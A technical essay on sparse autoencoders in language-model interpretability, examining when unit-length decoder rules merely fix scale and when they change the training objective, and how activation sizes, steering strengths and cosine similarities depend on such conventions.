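It is easy to see how training can differ when the optima do not. Treat the activation f and the decoder length c as two adjustable numbers with a = fc, and suppose the cost falls at rate g as a increases. A small step of plain gradient descent with step size η raises f by ηcg and c by ηfg, so a rises by about

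η(c² + f²)g.

If f = 2 and c = 1, the contribution is 2 and grows by 5ηg. If f = 4 and c = 0.5, the contribution is still 2 but grows by 16.25ηg. If a rule holds c at 1, only f can move, and the contribution grows by ηg. The same contribution changes at three different speeds. Adam alters these speeds but doesn't make them equal. Many latents in an SAE compete to explain the same data, so an early difference in speed can lead to a different dictionary.

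How the constraint is enforced may also matter. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Llama Scope* that removing part of each gradient adds noise to Adam's running averages and makes training less efficient. They give no experiment that isolates this effect.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a fairly direct comparison using Gated SAEs, in which one set of encoder outputs determines whether a latent fires and a rescaled copy determines how strongly. One version had unit-length decoder vectors and an ordinary L1 penalty, and the other had decoder vectors of any length and the norm-weighted penalty. The two versions traded sparsity against accuracy about equally well. But the unit-length version needed periodic resets of its dead latents, and about 40% were still dead in one layer, whereas the other version needed no resets. This fits Dorrell's result, although the versions also differed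 in an auxiliary term of the loss.

The penalty in a Gated SAE falls on the outputs that switch latents on, while the reconstruction uses a copy of those outputs multiplied by a trainable factor. Shrinking a decoder vector and raising this factor therefore lowers the norm-weighted penalty without changing the reconstruction. The auxiliary term adds a second reconstruction, made directly from the switching outputs, which gets worse if the decoder vectors shrink. But the original design used a frozen copy of the decoder for this second reconstruction, so its error could not correct the decoder vectors. The June 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that the decoder vectors kept shrinking and the factor kept growing until the researchers unfroze the copy. Weighting a penalty by decoder length makes it invariant only if the activation in the penalty is on the same scale as the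 one that multiplies the decoder vector.

### A different norm is a different penalty

A vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is only one way to measure its size. We could instead require the absolute values of each decoder vector's entries to add up to 1. This is the L1 norm again, applied to the decoder vector rather than to the activations.

For a finished dictionary this rule is as good a gauge fixing as unit length. Every nonzero decoder vector has exactly one positive multiple that satisfies it. Under an L1 penalty on the activations, though, it gives a different training problem. A decoder vector along the first axis is (1, 0) under both rules. A diagonal one is (0.707, 0.707) at unit length but (0.5, 0.5) under the new rule, so its length is only 0.707. To make a contribution of length a, it now needs an activation of 1.414a. The cost from the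 first example becomes

(2 − a)² + 1.414a,

and the best a falls from 1.5 to about 1.29. Along the axis it is still 1.5.

The gap widens in higher dimensions. In 16 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the axes has an L1 norm of 4 per unit of length, so the loss is (2 − a)² + 4a, which is smallest at a = 0. Training under the new rule would therefore drop this latent, but would keep it with a contribution norm of 1.5 if its vector lay along an axis. In a language model the axes may be individual neurons, so the rule would favour latents that use few neurons. Someone might want this, but it is a substantive restriction, separate from the choice of scale.

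Requiring some norm N of every decoder vector to equal 1 and then penalizing the activation is the same as penalizing N of the contribution. *Generalized Conditional Gradient for Sparse Estimation* (2014) treats the norm as a modelling choice. It describes dictionary learning with the vectors confined to the unit ball of a norm and notes that the form of the norm "also has an effect". There the norm only has to be at most 1, which is enough because under an L1 penalty a longer vector permits a smaller activation and so always lowers the penalty.

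Unit variance departs further from unit length. Consider a latent that fires with probability p and always at the same value v. Its variance is p(1 − p)v², so the rule sets v to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Its average L1 penalty is then

pv = √(p/(1 − p)).

The penalty does not depend on the norm of a latent's contribution. A latent that adds a vector of length 100 incurs the same penalty as one that adds a vector of length 0.01, provided they fire equally often.

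The unit-variance rule tends to exclude rare latents. Suppose the penalty weight is 1 and a contribution of length 2 belongs on 1% of the inputs. Leaving it out adds 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the average squared error. Including it under unit variance adds about 0.10 in penalty, so the best dictionary omits the latent. Under unit length, including it adds only 1.75 × 0.01 = 0.0175 to the total loss, so the best dictionary keeps it. At this penalty weight, unit variance excludes every such latent that fires on fewer than about 7% of inputs. A smaller weight would lower that threshold, but the penalty would still fall more slowly than the benefit as a latent becomes rarer. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, nearly all latents fire too rarely to pass such a threshold.

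Olshausen and Field's equal-variance rule also discounts amplitude. They mostly used a logarithmic penalty, so these figures don't carry over to their dictionary. They chose their penalties to favour, among activity patterns of equal variance, those with the fewest nonzero activations, so equal variance was part of how they defined sparseness.

### Rules that choose between latents

Many newer SAEs have no L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, and they train on the squared error alone. Shrinking all activations no longer reduces the loss, so nothing pushes the decoder vectors to grow longer. Gao and colleagues therefore call normalization optional for TopK.

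The unit-norm rule still has an effect, because TopK compares latents with one another. In the two-latent example, only input 2 activates both A and B, and its correct reconstruction is (4, 6). With k = 1, TopK drops one of them.

| Quantity that TopK compares | A | B | Latent kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation as fitted | 8 | 3 | A | 36 |
| Activation at unit length | 4 | 6 | B | 16 |
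| Activation at unit variance | 2.5 | 2 | A | 36 |

Rescaling a single latent can therefore change the output of a TopK SAE. In general, only reordering the latents or rescaling them all by a common factor leaves the output unchanged, so a TopK SAE has fewer such transformations than a ReLU SAE. When TopK works on raw activations, requiring unit-length decoder vectors rules out some functionally different SAEs, in which a latent gets priority by having a large activation and a short decoder vector.

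Gao and colleagues found that normalizing the decoder vectors slightly lowered the error of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32. A TopK SAE with free decoder lengths can represent every unit-length one and others too, so its lowest possible error cannot be higher. The benefit of normalizing must therefore have come from easier training. With L1 penalties, the evidence favored free lengths, so neither choice is better for optimization in general.

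He et al. let decoder vectors vary in length during training while still comparing latents fairly. In their 256 SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, TopK ranks latents by activation times decoder length, which is the norm of each latent's contribution. Rescaling a latent does not change this product, so it does not affect the selection. The SAE then uses the raw activations of the selected latents and their decoder vectors at their current lengths. After training, He et al. convert all decoder vectors to length 1. Unit length is only a gauge in this design, and a TopK SAE that keeps unit length throughout training has the same best solutions.

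Ranking by contribution norm is sensible but doesn't always minimize the error. If TopK drops several contributions that point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, so dropping them may cause less error than dropping one smaller contribution.

BatchTopK extends the comparison across inputs by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). If the batch is all ten inputs of the example and BatchTopK keeps five activations, then with the decoder vectors as fitted it keeps A's two activations of 8 and only three of B's five activations of 3, for a total squared error of 72. With the decoder vectors at unit length, it keeps B's five activations of 6 and drops both of A's, for an error of 32. The choice of scale now affects both which latents are dropped and on which inputs.

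After training, BatchTopK handles single inputs with one threshold for all latents, the average across batches of the smallest activation kept in each. A shared threshold compares latents indirectly, so it depends on scale in the same way. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for latents that respond to toxins and other virulent proteins, combines BatchTopK with unit-length decoder vectors, so both the selection and the threshold act on contribution norms.

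### Thresholds that belong to one latent

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. The activation function returns its input u unchanged if u exceeds θᵢ, and returns zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these SAEs with an L0 penalty on the number of active latents.

Whether a latent fires here does not depend on the other latents, and the penalty does not depend on the sizes of activations. We can multiply a latent's encoder row, bias and threshold by a positive c and divide its decoder vector by c. The latent then fires on the same inputs and makes the same contributions to the reconstruction, so the loss does not change, and requiring unit length is a gauge fixing for this objective.

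Learning the thresholds is more complicated. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a given input, because u is clearly above or below it, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace this gradient with an estimate based on the inputs for which u falls in a narrow window around the threshold. In their experiments, the window was 0.001 wide for every latent.

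The effect of this width depends on the latent's scale. For a latent with a threshold of 0.01, the window reaches 5% above and below the threshold. If the latent is scaled up by 10, the threshold becomes 0.1 but the window keeps its width, so it reaches only 0.5% above and below. About a tenth as many inputs then fall inside the window, which makes the estimate noisier. Scaling the latent down by 10 would make the estimate cruder, because the window would include inputs far from the threshold. Starting every threshold at 0.001 also has an effect that depends on scale. The update steps don't depend on scale, at least under plain gradient descent, because the program adjusts the logarithm of each threshold and so changes the threshold by a proportion.

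Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept decoder vectors at length 1 in their main JumpReLU experiments. They later removed the constraint and found the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, though they say they have not fully explored the consequences. One would expect this result if the objective is invariant and the window matters little in practice, but it does not establish that the individual latents were the same.

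In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a recipe for JumpReLU SAEs with free decoder lengths mixes invariant and scale-dependent parts. The sparsity penalty is λ Σᵢ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖), which rises with the contribution norm and levels off at λ for each latent. A second, much smaller penalty acts on latents that fail to fire, and it too includes the decoder length. Both are invariant. The window, however, has a fixed width of 2 on the raw scale. In terms of contribution norm, it is 1 wide for a latent with decoder length 0.5 and 4 wide for one with decoder length 2. Dividing the width by the decoder length would remove the difference. (Anthropic's 2 is not comparable with the 0.001 above, because the two teams scale their input data differently.)

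### Penalties on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested whether a common machine learning penalty on the squared size of a network's weights makes SAEs trained with different random seeds agree more often. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all encoder and decoder weights. They point out that if every decoder vector has length 1, the decoder's share of this sum is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder.

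In a ReLU SAE, let q be the length of a latent's encoder row times the length of its decoder vector, a product that rescaling doesn't change. If the decoder vector must have unit length, the squared-length penalty on the latent is q² + 1. If the lengths are free, training can balance them and reduce the penalty to 2q. For a weak latent with q = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 with free lengths and 0.01 + 1 with the unit-norm rule. For a strong latent with q = 3, it is 6 with free lengths and 9 + 1 with the rule. The added 1 is the same for every latent, so free lengths penalize weak latents relatively more, and the norm rule changes which dictionary is best.

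The weight penalty had a large effect in Jedryszek and Crook's experiments. They first trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder vector both had a close match in another run. With unit-length decoder vectors and an encoder that started as a copy of the decoder, the penalty raised the proportion of shared latents from under 2% to 22.5%, leaving out latents with dissimilar encoder and decoder directions. With the penalty but neither of these choices, the proportion was 2.9%. Because they changed both choices together, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was due to the norm rule.

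On a small language model, Jedryszek and Crook kept the decoder vectors at unit length throughout, and the penalty eliminated most of the latents in their TopK SAEs. At k = 40, for example, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. A likely reason is that a latent outside the top k gets no correction from the reconstruction error, while the penalty continues to shrink its encoder row. A shorter row gives smaller activations, which makes the latent even less likely to be selected. The proportion of shared latents among the survivors rose from under 2% to about 35%, but Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of this benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They did not train a small SAE without the penalty for comparison.

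### When unit length is only a gauge

The unit-norm rule fixes only the scale if rescaling a latent doesn't change the result of any term in the training objective or any selection step. The rule then picks one description of each solution without changing which solutions are best. If rescaling changes the result of any term or step, the rule also determines what that term or step measures.

| Training objective | Role of the unit-length rule |
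|---|---|
| L1 penalty weighted by decoder length | Gauge fixing |
| L1 penalty on raw activations | Makes the penalty measure contribution norm, without which there is no optimum |
| TopK or BatchTopK on activation times decoder length | Gauge fixing |
| TopK or BatchTopK on raw activations | Substantive restriction: latents can't gain priority through their scale |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | Gauge fixing for the objective, but it affects how thresholds learn |
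| Squared penalty on all weights | Substantive restriction: the penalty acts only on the encoder |

In the ordinary L1 SAE, the unit-norm rule both fixes the scale and makes the penalty measure the length of each latent's contribution. If the penalty should measure that length, fixing decoder vectors at length 1 gives the same optimum as letting their lengths vary and weighting the penalty by them. Using ordinary Euclidean length is a separate choice, which treats all directions alike and penalizes a latent in proportion to how much it adds. This choice affects which latents training keeps, and rescaling the finished dictionary does not undo that effect.

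## What does the size of an activation measure?

In the dictionary as fitted, latent A fires at 8 and latent B at 3. As we have seen, the unit-length and unit-variance conventions change both numbers. A fourth common convention divides each latent's activations by that latent's largest activation in the data, which gives A and B the same value.

| Convention | A when active | B when active | What the number measures |
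|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 8 | 3 | Nothing on its own |
| Decoder vectors of length 1 | 4 | 6 | How far the latent moves the reconstruction |
| Activations of variance 1 | 2.5 | 2 | How large the value is for a latent that varies this much |
| Largest activation 1 | 1 | 1 | How close the latent is to its maximum |

The raw numbers depend on the scale at which training happened to stop. The other three rows are invariants, and their results differ because they measure different quantities.

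When activations are scaled to unit variance, A ranks first only because it fires less often. If a latent always fires at the same value, this scaling makes that value depend only on how often the latent fires. Such a latent would have an activation of about 32 if it fired on one input in a thousand, even if its contribution were tiny.

Unit maximum depends on the data set, as unit variance does. If we add an eleventh input on which A fires at 16 and B is off, A's ordinary activations fall from 1 to 0.5 at unit maximum. At unit variance, they fall from 2.5 to about 1.6 while B's stay at about 2, so B now ranks above A. At unit length, A's ordinary activations stay at 4.

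### Contribution norms have units too

The "feature activation" that Templeton and colleagues report is the contribution norm. Rescaling does not change this norm, and B ranks first in the table when measured by it. Anthropic introduced this definition in its *Circuits Updates* in April 2024, a month before their paper came out.

The contribution norm still depends on the units of the data. Before training, Templeton and colleagues multiply the language model's internal vectors by a constant so that their average squared length equals their number of dimensions. A different constant would scale every contribution norm by the same factor. This wouldn't change the order of latents within one SAE, but it makes a norm of 6 in one model hard to compare with a norm of 4 in another.

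*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) absorbs the mean and standard deviation of the input data into the SAE's weights after training, then normalises the decoder vectors and adjusts the encoder to keep the output the same. Each activation then measures the norm of its feature's contribution in the original model's units. Comparing activations across models would still require dividing by the typical length of each model's internal vectors.

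### Removing a latent, and activation times gradient

Some measures need no convention because they use only the contribution. To remove a latent on some input we subtract fᵢdᵢ, which is the same vector at every scale. With r = x − x̂ for the error before the removal, the squared error changes by

‖fᵢdᵢ‖² + 2 r·(fᵢdᵢ).

In our example r is zero, so removing A on input 2 adds 16 to the squared error and removing B adds 36.

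The effect on the language model is usually more interesting. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey multiplied the activations of SAE latents in a four-layer model by 0 or by 2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Multiplying by 0 removes a latent's contribution and multiplying by 2 adds it a second time, so neither change depends on how the latents are scaled. Lindsey compared the effects with those of other changes of the same length. The preliminary results suggest that the model responds to the directions of latents more than chance would predict.

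Rerunning the model for every latent is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient. Let L be the model's loss and g its gradient with respect to the internal vector x, so that adding a small vector v to x changes L by about g·v. Raising fᵢ by a small amount ε adds εdᵢ to x, so L changes by about ε(dᵢ·g). The gradient of L with respect to the activation is therefore dᵢ·g. Now multiply it by the activation, and then rescale the latent:

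(c fᵢ)((dᵢ/c)·g) = fᵢ(dᵢ·g) = (fᵢdᵢ)·g.

The factor c cancels, and what remains is the contribution's product with the gradient.

Suppose that g is (3, 1) on input 2.

| On input 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the activation, as fitted | 1.5 | 2 |
| The same gradient at unit length | 3 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient, at either scale | 12 | 6 |

The gradient alone is larger for B as fitted but larger for A at unit length, so the ranking of latents by gradient depends on the convention. The product of activation and gradient is the same under both conventions. It estimates how far the loss would fall if we removed the latent, but the estimate can be poor for a large contribution because a gradient describes small changes.

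Here A affects the loss more than B does, even though B adds a longer vector, because the loss is more sensitive to changes along A's direction. We could not have learned this from the activations under any choice of scale.

Anthropic's researchers also proposed training SAEs with an L1 penalty on activation times gradient, so that only a few latents would affect the loss on each input. This penalty is invariant to rescaling, but their objective also kept the usual L1 penalty on raw activations, so it would still need a norm rule. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as those from ordinary SAEs.

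### How hard to steer

Steering means changing what a model writes by changing its internal vector as it writes, for example by adding a multiple of a decoder vector. The fitted decoder vectors for A and B have lengths 0.5 and 2, so adding 5 times each one moves the internal vector by 2.5 along A and by 10 along B. If we first normalise both decoder vectors to unit length, adding 5 times each one moves it by 5 along both.

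We could instead add the decoder vector times the latent's maximum activation. This product is the latent's largest contribution, so the push is 4 along A and 6 along B at any scale. Rescaling changes neither a fixed push along the unit-length decoder vector nor a fixed multiple of the maximum, but the two methods treat latents differently. For example, a fixed push of 5 is more than A ever contributes and less than B usually does.

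Jedryszek and Crook used a fixed push, adding 5 times a latent's unit-length decoder vector, and asked a language model to judge whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for an ordinary TopK SAE and 13.0% for one trained with a penalty on its weights. Both SAEs had unit-length decoder vectors, so differences in vector length can't explain the gap. But 5 may be a larger multiple of a latent's typical contribution in one SAE than in the other, and a test at one strength can't show whether the gap comes from this difference or from better directions.

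The steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) sets an SAE latent's steering strength as a multiple of its maximum activation. It compares SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several other methods on 500 concepts per test setting, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, it tests 14 multiples, keeps the one that scores best on half of the test instructions, and scores that one on the other half. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

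SAEs averaged 0.165 and prompting averaged 0.894. Wu, Arora and colleagues had taken the SAE maxima from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. When they recalculated the maxima on their own evaluation data, as they did for the other methods, the SAE score fell to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The small effect makes sense because if a maximum is twice as large as it should be, the search can pick a factor about half as large and steer the model by nearly the same amount.

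Replacing addition with clamping had a larger effect, lowering the SAE score to 0.088. Clamping sets the latent's activation to a target value instead of adding the target to the existing activation. Rescaling doesn't change the result of either method, so the difference comes from the intervention rather than a choice of convention. In Wu, Arora and colleagues' formula, clamping subtracts the encoder's pre-threshold output. That output can be nonzero when the latent is off, so the two methods can differ even then.

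Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from SAEs on the same benchmark. They clamped latents to absolute values between 100 and 575, tuning the value for each latent. They say AxBench used one factor for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the factor separately for each concept, so individual tuning is unlikely to account for the improvement. With labels from their own method, which matches latents to topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, steering came close to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights. When they instead steered 100 random latents using existing Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. The gain therefore more plausibly comes from better labels and a better selection of latents than from a new way of setting the strength.

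The scale matters more when the steering strength is itself the result. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest multiple of a decoder vector that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder vectors had close neighbours needed smaller multiples, with a rank correlation of −0.546 in the strongest case. If we doubled one decoder vector and halved its activations, the required multiple would halve, but the angles to its neighbours would stay the same. In a dictionary with free decoder lengths, such differences in length would weaken the correlation or create a false one. The Gemma SAEs in that study have unit-length decoder vectors, so the multiple equals the length of the added vector. For other dictionaries, the multiple times the decoder vector's length would give the same invariant.

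### Pushes in different models

Unit-length vectors don't make pushes comparable between models, because some models have much longer internal vectors than others. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. It accordingly steers with multiples of up to 1,000, 400 and 10. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the adjustment automatic by adding

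α‖h‖v̂

to the internal vector h, where v̂ has length 1. With α = 0.3, for example, the push is always 30% as long as h.

Without such an adjustment, it's easy to mistake a difference in units for a difference in strength. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that the lengths of its steering vectors differ between models by three orders of magnitude, and suggests that this partly explains why some models are easier to steer. Its longest vectors measure about 1,150 in Qwen-3 and 24 in Llama-3.2, a ratio of 48. In *Steering grids*, the average internal vector is 45 times longer in the Qwen model than in the Llama model. The two papers may use different model versions and layers, but the similar ratios suggest that much of the gap is a difference in units. These models also normalise the internal vector before each layer uses it,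 so greater length alone shouldn't make a feature more influential.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested the effect of correcting for this. They built directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average internal vector on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. When they used the raw directions with one fixed coefficient, steering seemed to become more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the raw directions ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the model's internal vectors, with no clear relation to model size.

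Wu, Zhao and Chen then made each push a set fraction of the internal vector's length and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend was no longer significant. The estimated gain per doubling of model size was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible. The apparent trend also depended on how success was measured, since raw pushes at a fixed layer showed no significant increase under a stricter measure.

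One can also set the strength by its effects. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that the choice "remains largely heuristic" and suggests first finding the strength at which the model's output breaks down. Below that limit, one picks the strength that brings in most of the concept with an acceptable loss of quality. If the search is fine enough, it finds the same product of strength and vector length, however long the steering vector is. For the same reason, the choice of maximum hardly matters in AxBench.

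### Shrinkage is a bias

The L1 penalty makes contributions too small, so the best contribution to a target of 2 may be only 1.5. Rescaling can't correct this because it doesn't change contributions, but it can hide the error. If a latent always contributes 1.5 when it should contribute 2, scaling its maximum activation to 1 gives the same activation, 1, as the correct contribution would.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage from the reconstructions. They define γ as the number by which one should divide all reconstructions to get the lowest squared error:

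γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂·x.

A γ of 1 means no bias in overall size, and a γ below 1 means shrinkage. For the single target of 2, γ is 1.5² / (1.5 × 2) = 0.75. The formula contains no activations or decoder vectors, so γ is the same in every gauge.

For attention outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 in ordinary L1 SAEs. The sparsest SAE, with about 11 active latents per input, had the lowest value. Making its reconstructions 40% longer would have minimized their error. Gated SAEs at the same place had values between 0.99 and 1.04. The pattern was less consistent in other parts of the model, where one ordinary SAE with more than 90% of its latents dead reached 2.18.

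Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also tested whether correcting the sizes would be enough. On a one-layer model, they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. The L1 penalty had therefore also made the encoder or decoder directions worse, and correcting the lengths afterwards can't undo that.

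Many SAEs from 2025 and 2026, including TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, do not penalize the size of activations. Anthropic's 2025 tanh penalty hardly shrinks large contributions. But *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) still trains ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder vectors, which together shrink contributions. A weight penalty like Jedryszek and Crook's could also bring back some shrinkage, because it shortens the encoder rows.

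### Two features, or two inputs

It is safer to say that a latent is twice as active on one input as on another than to say that it is twice as active as a different latent. Rescaling multiplies all of a latent's activations by the same number, so the ratio between its activations on two inputs stays the same. But the ratio between two latents' activations can take any positive value, because we can rescale each latent separately.

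Much of the evidence about what a latent means comes from comparing its activations on different inputs. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other bridges and tourist attractions. For this and three other latents, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fit the proposed meaning, and the texts with strong activations fit it well. Rescaling a latent would not change the order of its texts by activation strength.

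The ratio of a latent's activations on two inputs can still be biased. With the penalty weight used in the one-latent calculation, L1 subtracts 0.5 from each contribution, so contributions that should be 1 and 4 become 0.5 and 3.5, and the second is 7 times the first instead of 4 times. With TopK, a latent may be zero only because other latents were larger on that input. If k = 1 and TopK compares contribution norms, A is off on input 2 because B's contribution is larger, even though input 2 contains as much of A as input 1 does.

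A claim that one latent is stronger than another needs to name the quantity being compared. In the example, "B is stronger than A" is true of contribution norms, false of activation times gradient on input 2, and has no definite meaning for raw activations. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses both scale-dependent and scale-invariant measures to describe latents. The mean, standard deviation and maximum of a latent's activations change with its scale, so they are comparable between latents only after normalisation. Activation entropy, which measures how evenly a latent's total activation is spread over the inputs, needs no separate normalisation. It divides each activation by the latent's total, which cancels the scale, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On a range from 0 to 1, the entropy is about 0.30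 for A, which fires equally on two of the ten inputs, and 0.70 for B, which fires equally on five.

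## What can be read from the lengths and angles of decoder vectors?

The length of a decoder vector is uninformative on its own, because rescaling can make it any positive number. Researchers often compare directions instead, and treat two latents as related when their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite vectors. Dividing by the lengths removes the scale of each vector, but a result about recommender systems shows that cosine similarities can still be arbitrary.

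### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, a method for predicting which films or products people will like. The method gives each user and each item a low-dimensional vector and predicts a user's interest in an item by the dot product of their vectors. Companies then often compare the item vectors by cosine to find similar items.

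In a small example, two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first user's scores are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the second user's are 2 and 4. Doubling the first entry of both item vectors and halving the first entry of both user vectors leaves all four scores the same, but the item vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6.

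| Item vectors | User vectors | Cosine of the items | Sum of all squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, ±1) | (3, ±1) | 0 | 24 |
| (2, ±1) | (1.5, ±1) | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| (1, ±2) | (3, ±0.5) | −0.6 | 28.5 |
| (1.73, ±1) | (1.73, ±1) | 0.5 | 16 |

Whether training settles on one of these rows depends on the penalty. Let X be the table of what each user has consumed, let the rows of XA be the user vectors and let the rows of B be the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

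‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The scale cancels in the product ABᵀ, so the penalty on ABᵀ leaves the scale free. The penalty on XA and B acts on the user and item vectors separately, so it fixes the scale. In the example, this penalty is lowest for the last row of the table. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change either objective or any cosine.

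When the scale is free, the cosines can become useless. Steck and colleagues prove that if the vectors have as many entries as there are items, some choice of scale makes the cosine between every two different items 0. Each item is then similar only to itself, which they call "quite a bizarre result". In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, with 50 entries per vector, three reasonable choices of scale gave very different patterns of similarity. The penalty on ABᵀ had predicted new data better than the other penalty in earlier experiments, so it can't be dismissed as a bad choice.

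### A definite cosine can still be the wrong one

Penalising the user and item vectors separately gives a unique cosine, but its value depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the four scores in the example are the data. The closed-form solution that Steck and colleagues cite then gives the items a cosine of

4 / (8 − 2λ)

for any λ below 2. The cosine is close to 0.5 for a very weak penalty, 0.67 for λ = 1, and close to 1 as λ approaches 2. The data have not changed. A stronger penalty just shrinks the entry that distinguishes the two items faster than the entry they share. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

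They also suggest comparing predictions instead of the learned vectors. The two users' predicted scores are (4, 2) and (2, 4). The cosine between them is 0.8 whatever the scale of the learned vectors, and it measures how alike the users' predicted tastes are.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to training rather than to the cosine. Bouhsine argues that requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training removes the free scale. Normalising the vectors after training wouldn't help, because the cosine already divides by their lengths.

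Bouhsine's proof wrongly assumes that a rescaling can keep all item vectors at length 1 only if they are zero in every entry it changes. Stretching one entry can compensate for shrinking another. Suppose the items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and we multiply their first entries by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71. The items become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1. If we divide the users' entries by the same factors, every score stays the same, but the cosine between the items rises from 0 to 0.5.

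More items usually close this gap, since each adds an equation that the factors must satisfy. For vectors with k entries, k items in general position are enough to rule out rescaling. But the penalty on ABᵀ also lets us mix entries together, and ruling that out takes k(k + 1)/2 items. For 50 entries that is 1,275, more than the 1,000 items in the simulation.

The unit-length rule can also change the predictions. Suppose a third item scores 8 and 4, twice the first item's scores. Its vector must then be twice as long as the first item's, which the rule forbids. Bouhsine accepts that this restriction creates a "fundamentally different problem". That problem may be the right one to solve when only direction should matter.

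Bouhsine argues more generally that a similarity measure is meaningful if and only if the training objective rules out, or is unaffected by, the changes that would alter the measure. The example with λ shows that this condition isn't enough. Penalising the two sets of vectors separately gives a definite cosine for each λ, but different penalties give different cosines. We need outside evidence, such as the known clusters in a simulation, to tell which cosine measures similarity.

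### Rescaling a latent does not turn its decoder vector

In an SAE, rescaling multiplies a decoder vector by a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. Latents A and B have decoder vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 2), which stay at a right angle however they are rescaled. In ICA, the factor can also be negative, so the cosine between two vectors can change sign but not absolute value.

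In matrix factorization, by contrast, rescaling multiplies one entry of every item vector, which changes the vectors' directions. The counterpart of an item vector in a sparse dictionary is the list of all activations on one input. In the example with ten inputs, input 1 activates only latent A, input 2 activates both latents, and input 3 activates only latent B.

| Cosine between activation lists | Inputs 2 and 1 | Inputs 2 and 3 |
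|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Decoder vectors of length 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

When we compare SAE activations, input 2 looks more like input 1 with the decoder vectors as fitted, but more like input 3 when they are rescaled to length 1. Anyone who searches for similar texts this way therefore has to choose a scale for each latent. Comparing the reconstructions avoids this choice.

### Is ordinary length itself a convention?

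The vectors that an SAE describes have equivalent descriptions too. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a network whose next layer multiplies the internal vector h by a matrix W. We can replace h by Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and W by WD⁻¹. The result is the same, since

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

A dictionary for the new internal vectors has decoder vectors Ddᵢ, and the dot product of two of them is

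(Ddᵢ)·(Ddⱼ) = dᵢᵀ(DᵀD)dⱼ.

Unless DᵀD is the identity matrix, which makes D a rotation or a reflection, some lengths or angles change.

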